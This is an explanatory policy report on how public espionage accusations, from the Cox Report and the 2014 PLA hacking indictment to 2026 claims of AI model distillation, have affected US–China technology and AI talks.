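# How public espionage disputes affect US–China technology talks

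## What counts as a public espionage dispute, and what it can do to talks

The United States and China first held official talks on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2024, and in September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. It is unclear what would happen to that dialogue if one government publicly accused the other of stealing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at the time.

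The United States and China now have AI talks and commitments that a public espionage dispute could put at risk. Washington calls the new forum the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and Beijing calls it the China–US AI Dialogue. Apart from the name, the two announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly the same, and both promise a direct line for warning the other side of AI incidents. By November the agenda also included methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two leaders met in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent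 says* (2026).

No known case directly shows how public espionage disputes affect US–China technology talks. But the two governments have quarrelled publicly over stolen technology since the 1990s, often while official talks were under way. These disputes did not always disrupt the talks. China suspended a working group on cyber issues in May 2014, after American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking. But in September 2026, the two presidents agreed on the AI dialogue less than three weeks after American agencies had accused Chinese companies of copying American models.

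### How a theft becomes public

Governments often complain about spying in private, by summoning an ambassador or delivering a formal protest, and the accused government can ignore the complaint or deal with it quietly. A dispute becomes public when someone openly ties a theft to a foreign state or to people working for it. The accused government then has to decide how to respond publicly.

Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, collected 164 cases from May 2014 to May 2023 in which the United States, Germany, Australia or Japan officially tied a cyber operation to a named state. The United States accounted for 109. They sort the cases by channel: political statements, technical publications, and criminal charges or sanctions. They leave out press leaks and company reports because no government officially endorses them. The table includes both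 because they also matter for the effect on talks.

| Form | Who speaks | Proof shown | Demand attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indictment | Federal prosecutors | Usually the most: named people, victims, dates, methods | None on the foreign government; the people charged risk arrest if they travel |
| Public attribution | The White House or a foreign ministry, often with allies | Some details of the operation; evidence only sometimes | Sometimes a call to stop, or a warning of further steps |
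| Technical advisory | Cybersecurity, police and intelligence agencies | Methods and technical traces that companies can look for | Advice to likely victims on defending themselves |
| Sanctions | The Treasury | An account of the conduct it is punishing | A penalty, with an implied demand to stop |
| Press leak | Officials who withhold their names | Whatever the reporter can print | None |
| Company report | A security firm or the victim | Anything from a bare claim to extensive technical detail | None that a government has to answer for |

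The rows overlap because an indictment or an advisory can contain a public attribution, which in the wide sense is any open statement by a government that a named state or group carried out an intrusion or theft. About a third of the American cases that Rupp and Paulus counted used several channels at once, and in four instances from 2020 on, Washington used all three types together.

The officials who make the accusations seldom run the talks. The State Department spoke in only about 13 per cent of the American cases. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Department of Homeland Security, with its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), spoke most often. Rupp and Paulus also report that the White House does not know whether prosecutors are preparing an indictment, although it can tell the Treasury to work on sanctions. This separation is a custom that a president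 could ignore, since the Justice Department belongs to the executive branch. An indictment in the week before a meeting may therefore be a coincidence of the court calendar, but Beijing cannot easily tell and has good reason to suspect that the timing was planned.

Leaks are even harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether a senior official planted the story or someone talked without permission. Companies have their own motives for going public. Kristen Eichensehr, a law professor, points out in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* that exposing a government's hackers is good publicity for a security firm. A firm can also publish its findings and do nothing more, whereas a government that accuses another comes under pressure to respond with charges, sanctions or a cyber operation. That pressure can deter a government from accusing anyone.

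A government that wants to protect its talks may not control when an espionage dispute becomes public. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a report on a hacking unit of the Chinese army, more than a year before the Justice Department unsealed charges against members of the same unit. In his chapter of *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, by Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), Jon Bateman thinks such cases encourage leaders to go public quickly, because critics will attack them if somebody else later reveals what they withheld. He also lists reasons for staying silent, including the wish to avoid friction while negotiating with the accused country on something more important.

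### Official and unofficial talks

In this report, a technology dialogue means regular official talks between the US and Chinese governments on a technology and its risks. Diplomats call such government-to-government contact track 1. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) distinguishes it from two unofficial kinds of dialogue. In track 1.5, serving officials attend in a private capacity alongside outside experts. In track 2, no officials take part, though many participants know their government's position well and report back to it.

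Neither track 1.5 nor track 2 talks can commit a government to anything, but they let people depart from their talking points and try out ideas without press coverage. They can also continue after official talks have broken down, which is why they come up so often in the history of US–China disputes. USIP took an American delegation to Beijing for track 1.5 meetings on avoiding crises, with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations leading the Chinese side. The volume by Levite and colleagues came out of a similar effort, in which researchers from the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies discussed public accusations of hacking for more than half a year, mostly by video, and ended with seven joint recommendations. Such talks occasionally become official negotiations. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives the 1993 Oslo Accords between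 Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization as a track 2 example.

When a government suspends an official dialogue, experts on both sides may well keep meeting, but they cannot operate an incident line or agree on a rule for military AI.

### Two views of what is wrong with spying

American officials do not object to espionage as such. In 2015 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect in the theft of records from the federal Office of Personnel Management. He added that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" and that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same.

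Washington does object to commercial cyber espionage, which is hacking to give a country's companies an advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* describes the 2014 charges as part of an effort to establish an international norm against it. In the 2015 cyber agreement, Xi and Barack Obama promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for the benefit of companies. American officials defend the distinction between commercial and national security espionage by arguing that stolen trade secrets make the firms that paid for the research less competitive. The distinction is also convenient because it allows Washington to condemn commercial hacking without giving up its own hacking for national security. Bateman notes that the United States has been reluctant to accept any norm that would restrict national security spying.

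Chinese officials generally deny the accusations and say that the evidence is too weak. They also point to the United States' own spying, and their best-known example is the documents that Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, disclosed in 2013 about the agency's worldwide surveillance. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar who wrote the chapter on Chinese views for Levite and colleagues, says that Beijing would like a wider agreement under which neither country conducts cyber operations against the other. Washington regards such operations as a sovereign right. In Beijing's view, the distinction between commercial and other spying restricts only China.

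Until recently, China seldom made detailed accusations of its own. Lu wrote in 2022 that it had made none apart from joining the condemnation after Snowden, while Rupp and Paulus date the first ones to 2020. China now makes them regularly, so either government can start a public espionage dispute. In October 2025, for example, Beijing accused the NSA of hacking China's national time center (Fortune, *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’*, 2025).

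The charge of double standards has some force against the American position on what spying is acceptable, but it has no bearing on whether a particular theft took place. Bateman found no public attribution by the US government that later proved wrong. This is only some reassurance, because outsiders rarely see enough of the evidence to prove an attribution wrong. Another American reply is that the Chinese government controls its own networks well enough to know whether the accusation is true. If so, more proof would do little to change minds in Beijing and would mainly help persuade allies, companies and the American public.

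### Copying a model and copying its answers

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust during training until the model's output is useful. Anyone who copies the weights and has the hardware to run them can use the model without the developer's knowledge, train it further, or undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. Some developers publish their weights, but the leading American companies keep those of their best models secret, so a thief would have to break into their systems or recruit someone with access.

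In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to answer in the same way. This passes on abilities, mostly in the areas the questions covered, and can save a lot of money. The developer never obtains a copy of the stronger model, and it still needs a model to train and the computers to train it on.

Both governments agree that distillation is an ordinary technique. The advisory behind the 2026 accusations, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls it "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research". The agencies object to the scale and the means of access. They allege that Chinese companies, in breach of the American companies' terms of use, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used intermediaries that concealed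 where requests came from. China's commerce ministry responded that Washington was politicising a normal technical and commercial matter, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Someone who distils a model is a customer of sorts, so the first complaint against them is breach of contract. Copying weights without permission is theft of a trade secret, and probably involves a computer crime. A company can respond to distillation by closing suspicious accounts or, as the agencies recommend, subtly altering the answers it sends them, but it cannot recall weights that have already been copied.

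The accusations also have different targets. In the advisory, the agencies blamed named companies and said only that the Chinese government was likely aware. An announcement that state hackers had taken a set of weights would accuse the state itself. The distillation dispute may therefore be a poor guide to how Beijing would respond to the more serious charge.

### Four outcomes, and what to ask of each episode

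A public accusation can affect official talks in four ways. A government may announce that it is suspending them, without giving a date for their return. It may postpone a meeting but leave the forum in place. The talks may continue as planned despite angry press statements. Or the dispute may push the two sides towards a new agreement, either on the theft or on the technology behind it. A single dispute can have more than one of these effects. Sixteen months after China suspended the working group in 2014, the two presidents concluded the 2015 cyber agreement, which set up new talks.

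Five questions help in comparing the episodes. The first is what the accuser published, since an indictment that gives names is harder to ignore than an anonymous quotation in a newspaper. The second is what the accuser demanded, if anything. The accused government can bargain over a specific demand, but it can do little about a condemnation alone except deny it.

The value of the talks to each side is harder to establish, because governments have reasons to exaggerate it or play it down. It may still explain a good deal about whether talks continue after a dispute. A government loses little by walking out of meetings that were producing nothing, and it may put up with a serious insult to keep a summit it wants.

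Elections, tariffs, arms sales to Taiwan or a planned state visit can also determine whether a meeting goes ahead, and there are too few episodes to separate their effects from those of the accusations. The accusations are also an unrepresentative sample, because governments choose which thefts to reveal and when. If Washington tends to keep quiet when it needs something from Beijing, most of its accusations will come when relations are already poor, and they will seem to damage talks more than they do.

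The last thing to consider is the state of the talks a year later. News outlets report a cancelled meeting that day, but may give its replacement three months later only a paragraph. A forum may also continue to exist formally but never meet again.

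## Nuclear laboratory exchanges and the Cox Report, 1994 to 2016

In the mid-1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists began working together on guarding nuclear material and checking that countries keep to arms control treaties. The work stopped in 1999, after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the two countries' weapons laboratories have never resumed it. This is the earliest close precedent for a theft dispute ending cooperation on the safety of a strategic technology. Unlike in the AI dialogue, government officials did not take part in the exchanges, although both governments supervised and approved them.

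### What the laboratories did together

The contacts began in the years after Washington and Beijing established diplomatic relations in 1979. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives the fullest account. Siegfried Hecker, who from 1986 to 1997 directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, describes how Yang Fujia, a Shanghai physicist with close ties to China's weapons programme, brought Chinese bomb designers to Los Alamos and arranged for Americans to see Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. The Americans also used the visits to gather information. Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, took rock samples home from Lop Nur in 1982 for his old colleagues to analyse. Three of the five Americans who went in 1990 had links to intelligence work, and their hosts knew it. According to The Foreign Service Journal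 (2026), what visitors learned about the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

A formal programme followed in 1994. Chinese weapons officials toured the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories in February. In July the State Department asked the Energy Department, which owns the laboratories, to set up regular scientific contacts. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) identifies the main partner as the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body, also took part.

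Hecker had wanted the exchanges to cover basic science and warhead safety. He and his colleagues suspected that an accident with the conventional explosive in a Chinese warhead could set off a nuclear explosion. The State Department chose a narrower programme of arms control, non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Each country paid its own costs, and even at the programme's peak the American side employed the equivalent of only two full-time scientists at each laboratory.

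Much of the work concerned material protection, control and accounting, which requires a country to keep thieves away from its plutonium and enriched uranium and to measure and record its stocks carefully enough to notice if an employee takes some. On 21 July 1998 the two sides opened a joint demonstration of such a system outside Beijing, in a vault-like room that held real nuclear material. The Chinese supplied the material and the instruments for measuring it, and the Americans supplied intrusion sensors, a display for entries and alarms, and accounting software. Scientists from both countries also wrote a primer on the subject in English and Chinese.

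Work on verifying the nuclear test ban was more sensitive. Both countries had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, in 1996, and the laboratories compared computer models for tracing airborne radioactive material back to its source. That year the Americans also proposed a joint study of the ground tremors from mining, to help monitors tell them from nuclear tests. The Chinese institute that had run the country's test programme refused, because it feared the data would reveal the size of past explosions. By late 1998, however, the joint steering committee's list of next projects included seismic work with that institute and the use of one of the demonstrated techniques at a Chinese fuel plant.

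### The accusations and the evidence

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under the Republican Christopher Cox to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. The committee added the nuclear laboratories to its inquiry only in October. It sent a classified report to the president and Congress on 3 January 1999, and a censored version came out on 25 May.

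The committee said that China had stolen design information on the neutron bomb and on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles. It expected China to use this information in its next generation of weapons. The little evidence it made public was that a Chinese informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan in 1995 with a document containing details of the W-88, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The committee also portrayed the laboratory exchanges as a way secrets had reached China.

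On 6 March 1999 the New York Times reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that it had dismissed a scientist, whom officials identified as Wen Ho Lee. Nine months later prosecutors charged him with moving restricted files to an insecure computer, but they never charged him with passing them to China. They persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. Lee eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised when releasing him. In September 2000 the newspaper's editors admitted that they had been too trusting of government sources. Hecker thinks "mishandling" is too mild a word for what Lee did over many years.

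The most detailed criticism came from a group at Stanford University. *The Cox Committee Report: An Assessment* (Johnston, Panofsky et al., 1999) points out that the committee gave readers no way to tell how much China had learned from spying, how much from published sources and how much from its own research. Only about 35 of the committee's 900 pages dealt with nuclear weapons. The Stanford group also doubted that stolen information would let China field a new generation of warheads without testing them, which is one way warhead designs differ from model weights.

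China probably did steal classified information. An intelligence panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in April 1999 that Chinese spies had obtained some, including at least basic design information on the W-88 warhead, and that this had probably sped up China's weapons work. The panel thought China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it saw no effect yet on the weapons China had deployed. It also wanted the government to assess the value of the laboratory contacts before ending them.

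Nobody has shown that the secrets leaked through the exchange programme. This is very unlikely for the W-88, because the informant appeared in 1995, before the programme held its first workshops in 1996. The visits of the 1980s are harder to rule out as a source. Johnston and colleagues describe strict precautions in the later programme. Chinese visitors stayed out of classified areas, apart from courtesy calls on the laboratory director, and at Livermore counterintelligence staff briefed American scientists before each trip and questioned them afterwards.

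Most of this defence comes from people with a stake in the programme. Hecker helped found it, Nancy Prindle managed Sandia's part in it, and Marco Di Capua, the Livermore physicist who wrote the Stanford group's chapter on the exchanges, handled Chinese affairs at his laboratory. Their account of the controls is specific enough to be credible, but they would be slow to see the programme's drawbacks.

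Hecker himself gives a reason to worry about those costs. He thinks the Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories trained people and organised research, and that the Chinese academy later rebuilt itself along American lines. An exchange can therefore help a rival's weapons programme without revealing anything classified. It is fair to ask whether the United States got enough in return, but the committee never tried to answer that question, as Panofsky complained in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*.

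### How the exchanges stopped

The Chinese side pulled back first. In February 1999, after the White House had released some of the committee's conclusions, the institute responsible for China's past nuclear tests told the Americans that the seismic work would have to wait for a better time. The China Institute of Atomic Energy postponed a spring visit by American officials. Sha Zukang, the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, withdrew from a meeting at Sandia because he thought a Chinese official's presence at an American weapons laboratory would inflame feelings further.

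The uproar over Los Alamos followed in March. On 7 May, American aircraft in NATO's war against Yugoslavia bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called it an accident, and Beijing maintained that it was deliberate. The public version of the Cox Report came out less than three weeks later. The Independent reported that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded by telling reporters that Americans were spreading rumours of nuclear theft to draw attention away from the bombing.

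It is not clear which government finally ended the programme. Hecker says that China broke off all contact with the American laboratories. Medeiros (2001), in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus*, says that the Clinton administration halted the exchanges and that the Energy Department was under a two-year ban on contact with Chinese weapons laboratories. Both accounts can be right, as Medeiros adds that the Chinese were no more willing to meet than the Americans were.

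The bombing cannot explain the cancellations that came three months before it, though it could have ended the programme by itself. In response to the bombing, Beijing froze nearly all official talks with Washington on arms control and non-proliferation for about fourteen months, until July 2000. It made an exception in spring 2000 to prepare for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The official talks then resumed, but the laboratory exchanges did not. When Chinese officials later set conditions for restarting the exchanges, they asked Washington to repudiate what the Cox Report had implied, and in Hecker's account they did not mention Belgrade. The bombing probably deepened the break in 1999, but the espionage charges better explain why it lasted.

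Some nuclear contact survived throughout. The two countries kept working together on the safety of civilian nuclear power stations, and a US nuclear regulatory commissioner visited China in 2001. Chinese weapons scientists also kept meeting American academics unofficially. One of those academics, John Lewis of Stanford, made it possible to resume the laboratory exchanges.

### A partial return

Lewis took Hecker to North Korea in January 2004, and on the way home Hecker met Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons academy, in Beijing. Hu wanted to resume work with the American laboratories. But General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, first wanted a senior American official to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, favoured resuming the exchanges, but he could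 get the Bush administration to accept only "legal" and not "beneficial", because too many officials still believed the Cox Report's insinuations.

Qian's insistence was partly personal. Many people in China had heard the American accusations and believed them, so the families of the country's leading weapons scientists wondered whether the scientists had merely copied the Americans. Hu told Hecker that the affair had damaged both him and Qian. A public accusation of theft can humiliate the people in the accused country who most want to cooperate. A letter would have cost Washington little money and revealed no secrets, but neither the Bush nor the Obama administration would sign one on Qian's terms.

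Civilian work resumed without the letter. In January 2004 the US energy secretary signed an agreement with China on countering nuclear terrorism, and in May 2005 the two countries held a second demonstration of nuclear security equipment near Beijing. Before the 2008 Olympics, American specialists helped secure radioactive material near the venues. According to Pacific Forum, a joint nuclear security centre was announced at a summit in Washington in 2010. The two governments signed a memorandum on it in January 2011, and the centre opened in Beijing on 18 March 2016.

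On the civilian side, the gap lasted about five years if measured to the 2004 agreement, or nearly seven if measured between the two demonstrations. The new centre came seventeen years after the break. Direct exchanges between weapons laboratories have been suspended for more than 25 years. In *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations*, Pregenzer (2011) was still suggesting that the two sides extend their work to military sites. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, calls the lack of direct cooperation on China's military nuclear material a critical gap.

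The United States lost access to the people who build China's weapons, and early discussions of warhead safety and test-ban verification ended. Any loss of security for China's nuclear material is harder to judge. Hecker believes the weapons academy learned better practices from the civilian institute, but he says the Americans lost the contacts that would have let them check. The academy had worked with Russian weapons institutes since the early 1990s and was still doing so in 2020.

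The programme might have disappointed both sides even without the Cox Report. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on nuclear material protection and related matters, the subject the Americans were most willing to discuss. Hu wanted the exchanges to cover basic science, which Washington had already excluded from the programme in the 1990s.

### Bans written into law

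Congress also responded to the technology disputes of the late 1990s by passing a law that moved control of commercial satellite exports back to the State Department, while the Cox Committee was still investigating. The Stanford group found that the new rules slowed sales to allies as well as to China, and required universities to get approval even for preliminary talks about research satellites.

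Congress restricted NASA more directly in 2011. The Wolf Amendment, named after the Republican congressman Frank Wolf, bars the agency from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorises it. Wolf was worried about Chinese espionage and objected to China's human rights record. Later versions also allow an activity if NASA certifies to Congress that it carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology, and the agency can still meet Chinese counterparts in multilateral settings.

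The Wolf Amendment is a clause in annual spending laws, so it lapses unless Congress renews it. Congress was still renewing it in 2024, nine years after Wolf retired. Keeping the clause takes little effort, but a member who wants to remove it has to argue in public for closer work with China.

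## The Cyber Working Group, 2013 to 2014

The quarrel over warhead designs had ended five years of cooperation. In 2013, public American accusations that the Chinese army was hacking for commercial secrets helped start the Cyber Working Group, the two countries' first formal talks on cyber issues. China suspended the group in May 2014, after American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers, and it never met again.

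### From private complaints to public demands

The Obama administration first complained in private. In 2012 officials from the State Department and the Pentagon spent four hours in Beijing presenting evidence that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had hacked American companies to help Chinese ones. According to The Washington Post's *Indictment of PLA hackers is part of broad U.S. strategy*, they went through three cases in detail, including what the hackers had taken and when. The Chinese officials seemed shocked and denied everything. The administration then decided to raise the matter at every high-level meeting.

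An unofficial dialogue on cyber issues already existed. China had proposed it in 2009 to counter American complaints about spying, according to *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace* (Harold, Libicki and Cevallos, 2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, led the American side. More serving officials attended over the years, but the two sides' positions hardly changed.

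In February 2013 Mandiant published a report on a hacking group that it identified as the PLA's Shanghai-based Unit 61398. The firm linked the unit to more than 100 intrusions since 2006, across 20 sectors of the American economy. Harold and colleagues call this the first public argument that the Chinese government itself, rather than freelance hackers, was behind commercial spying. That month the Department of Homeland Security began sending companies the internet addresses and technical traces of PLA hackers. After Mandiant published its evidence, American officials could name China more freely.

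In a speech in March 2013, Tom Donilon, Obama's national security adviser, asked China to stop the spying, investigate the allegations and join talks on how governments should behave in cyberspace. China could accept the last request without admitting to any theft. On 13 April, less than two months after Mandiant's report, Secretary of State John Kerry announced the working group during a visit to Beijing.

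China had not conceded any of the accusations. Its Foreign Ministry had just dismissed a survey in which more than a quarter of the American Chamber of Commerce's members in China reported data theft, and had told Washington to stop "hyping cybersecurity issues" (AFP, *China, US to set up cybersecurity working group*, 2013).

The order of events suggests that publicity achieved what the private meeting in 2012 had not. It was probably not the only cause, because Xi had become president in March and both governments wanted to start well with the new leadership. But the group was an American project from the beginning. China Business Review's *The first US-China cybersecurity working group meets next week* describes the talks as part of Washington's effort to press China over stolen trade secrets. Harold and colleagues interviewed Chinese officials and experts two years later and concluded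 that the Chinese saw such talks mainly as a way to calm the Americans down.

### The Snowden disclosures and the first meetings

Obama and Xi met at the Sunnylands estate in California in June 2013. In *Cyberspace*, Segal (2014) judges Chinese cyber espionage to have been the defining issue of the summit, where China agreed to regular high-level talks. But two days before the summit, the Guardian had published the first of Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance. The BBC's *US-China cyber security working group meets* reports that Snowden then told a Hong Kong newspaper the agency had carried out more than 61,000 hacking operations worldwide, many against targets in Hong Kong and mainland China. One of the targets was Tsinghua University in Beijing.

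Until then, the United States had made the accusations and China had mostly denied them. Chinese officials could now cite internal US government documents in reply. A senior US defence official told The Washington Post that whenever Americans complained about military hackers breaking into private companies, the Chinese would call the United States "the king of all hacking". American officials relied on their usual distinction between national security and commercial espionage. Obama later issued a directive that forbade collecting foreign trade secrets to help American businesses.

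This answer was weaker than it sounded because, as the Chinese pointed out, the American definition of national security includes gaining an advantage in trade negotiations. Harold and colleagues also think that the disclosures made it harder for Washington to persuade other countries to join it in pressuring China. The talks still went ahead, and the group first met in Washington on 8 July, a month after the leaks began.

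Christopher Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, and Dai Bing of the Chinese Foreign Ministry led the two delegations, which included military and civilian officials. At China's request, the Americans agreed to separate economic theft from military operations and espionage, according to a 2017 National University of Singapore document. Painter told reporters that both sides had made practical proposals (Chen, *China, US hold talks on cyber security*, 2013).

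The results were modest. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2013) lists plans to talk more about international norms and to improve cooperation between the two countries' computer emergency teams, which help organisations respond to attacks. The two governments recognised the group as their "main platform" for cyber talks and agreed to meet again by the end of the year.

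A more substantial agreement came in June, before the working group had met. Arms Control Today (2013) reported that China had accepted, in a United Nations expert group, that existing international law applies in cyberspace, a position it had previously opposed. The working group offered a place to discuss what the principle meant in practice. The Council on Foreign Relations thought such rules were the one possible bright spot in the talks, and expected progress on commercial spying to be extremely slow if it came at all.

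The second meeting took place in Beijing in the first week of December. Segal's *Chinese Predictions for Cyberspace in 2014* noted soon afterwards that neither government had published any results. Hoping to reduce misunderstandings, the Americans explained their doctrine, the principles by which their armed forces would use cyber operations. The Chinese offered nothing similar. The New York Times' *U.S. Tries Candor to Assure China on Cyberattacks* (2014) described a quiet American briefing for Chinese military leaders in the months before the US defence secretary visited Beijing in April 2014. That briefing and the December meeting may have been the same event. The third meeting was due in July.

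### Five officers and 31 charges

The Justice Department had been preparing criminal cases throughout this period. In 2012 John Carlin, then a senior official in its national security division, started a programme to train prosecutors to investigate hacking by foreign governments. On 19 May 2014 the department published an indictment of five officers of Unit 61398, with their names, photographs and alleged methods. Attorney General Eric Holder called the charges the first against "known state actors" for hacking American commercial targets (*Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the Press Conference Announcing U.S. Charges*).

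Five of the six victims were companies, and the sixth was a trade union. The U.S. Department of Justice (2014) said each had been dealing with Chinese companies or disputing Chinese trade practices when the hackers attacked.

| Victim | Dealings with China at the time | What the hackers allegedly took |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | Building four nuclear reactors in China and negotiating with a state-owned company | Designs for pipes and their supports; executives' emails about the Chinese company |
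| SolarWorld | A trade dispute over cheap Chinese solar products | Thousands of files on costs, finances and production; letters to and from its lawyers |
| U.S. Steel | Trade cases against Chinese steelmakers | Names and descriptions of company computers |
| Allegheny Technologies | A joint venture and a trade dispute with the same state-owned company | Login details for almost every employee |
| United Steelworkers | Public disputes over Chinese trade practices | Senior staff's emails about strategy |
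| Alcoa | A new partnership with a state-owned company | Thousands of emails and attachments, some about the partnership |

The prosecutors also said that between 2006 and 2009 the unit had assigned one of the five, Huang Zhenyu, to do programming for a Chinese state-owned company, including work on a secret database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries. This allegation mattered to the American argument because it linked army hackers to a particular company that could profit from their work.

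The 31 counts only partly matched what American diplomats had asked China to stop. One was for conspiracy, eight for breaking into computers for commercial gain, fourteen for sending damaging code and six for identity theft. Only the last two dealt specifically with economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. The Diplomat (2015) objected that just one count matched Washington's request. This is too harsh, because the eight break-in counts also allege a commercial purpose. But Harold and colleagues likewise found little sign of stolen inventions in the indictment. Most of the material would have helped Chinese companies in negotiations or lawsuits, and Washington was poorly placed to object to that because it spies on trade negotiators itself.

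The computer crime law behind many of the counts applies in the same way to break-ins at the Pentagon and at a steel company, and some American officials also blurred the distinction between commercial and national security spying. At the press conference, just after Holder had explained that the case was about spying to help companies, Robert Anderson of the FBI called such charges "the new normal" and promised to pursue attackers "whether for criminal or national security purposes". Chinese officials who doubted that Washington would limit its charges to commercial spying could cite Anderson's statement.

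Justice Department officials told The Washington Post that the United States went public with charges because talks had brought little progress. In Brookings' *Unit 61398 Indictment Exposes Real Faces and Names Behind Shanghai Keyboards*, Carlin stressed the value of identifying the individuals. He also argued that charges could justify economic sanctions, give diplomats evidence to use and encourage other governments to act. *US hacking charges against China for economic cyber-spying*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that American businesses also wanted protection. Another Brookings commentary described the charges as an attempt to rebuild the pressure on China that Washington had lost after the Snowden leaks.

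Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on the Chinese military, suggested that the charges may also have been a hint to China's civilian leaders to get the army's hackers under control. Xi had taken charge of a new leading group on internet security in February 2014.

Rupp and Paulus found that the White House often does not know what prosecutors are preparing, but senior officials approved this indictment as part of a strategy that dated from early 2012. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the announcement had been in preparation for at least a year. A senior official said afterwards that Washington could not have shown it was serious without some friction. The administration had therefore accepted a risk to the talks, although it hoped they would continue.

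### China's response

China replied the same day. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), spokesman Qin Gang said the United States had fabricated the facts and should withdraw the indictment. He denied that the Chinese government or military had ever taken part in stealing trade secrets, and accused the United States of spying on foreign leaders, companies and individuals.

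At the end of the statement, Qin announced that China had "decided to suspend activities" of the working group, citing a "lack of sincerity on the part of the US" about solving cyber issues through dialogue. He gave no date for resuming them and warned that China would react further as the situation developed.

That night an assistant foreign minister summoned Max Baucus, the American ambassador, to receive a protest. The next day the State Internet Information Office called the United States the biggest attacker of Chinese cyberspace. *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (Tandon, 2014) reported the office's claim that 2,077 American servers had directly controlled 1.18 million computers in China over two months. The figures did not show that the US government was responsible, since criminals everywhere rent or hijack servers in the United States. China had often made the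 same objection when Americans traced attacks to Chinese addresses.

On 27 May China published a longer attack on American spying, which appears in Beijing Review's *The United States' Global Surveillance Record* (2014) and is based largely on Snowden's documents. In the People's Daily article *US Indictment of Chinese Officers for Cyberespionage Is a Fabrication*, Chen and Meng (2014) urged the government to go further and "strike back decisively". Some observers expected China to charge or name NSA staff in return, but it did not.

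American technology companies may have suffered more than American diplomats. In *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2014*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations noted that Chinese pressure on them had increased notably by the end of the year. He attributed this partly to the NSA disclosures, which had given Beijing its own reasons to distrust American equipment. It is impossible to say how much the indictment added to the pressure.

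### What stopped and what went on

The State Department said it regretted the suspension and expected the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the annual meeting of senior officials from both governments, to take place in July as planned. In late June, Daniel Russel, the department's senior official for East Asia, said the United States would use the meeting to ask China to resume the working group (Pennington, 2014, *US seeks resumption of cyber talks with China*). A White House adviser was optimistic that China would agree.

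The 2014 Strategic and Economic Dialogue took place in Beijing on 9 and 10 July, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2014). At the closing press conference, Yang Jiechi, China's senior foreign policy official, said he hoped the United States would "create conditions" for cyber talks. U.S. Secretary of State John Kerry complained about the theft of intellectual property and said both sides agreed it was important to keep discussing the subject. FCW's *No thawing of cyber tensions on Kerry's Beijing trip* (2014) reported that the American delegation went home without a date for another meeting.

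Nearly all other talks between the two governments continued. The working group had been part of a larger forum, the Strategic Security Dialogue, where diplomats and military officers discussed the most sensitive security questions. That forum held its fourth round in 2014, according to the list of results that InsuranceNewsNet reprinted, and the two governments reaffirmed their plans for military relations.

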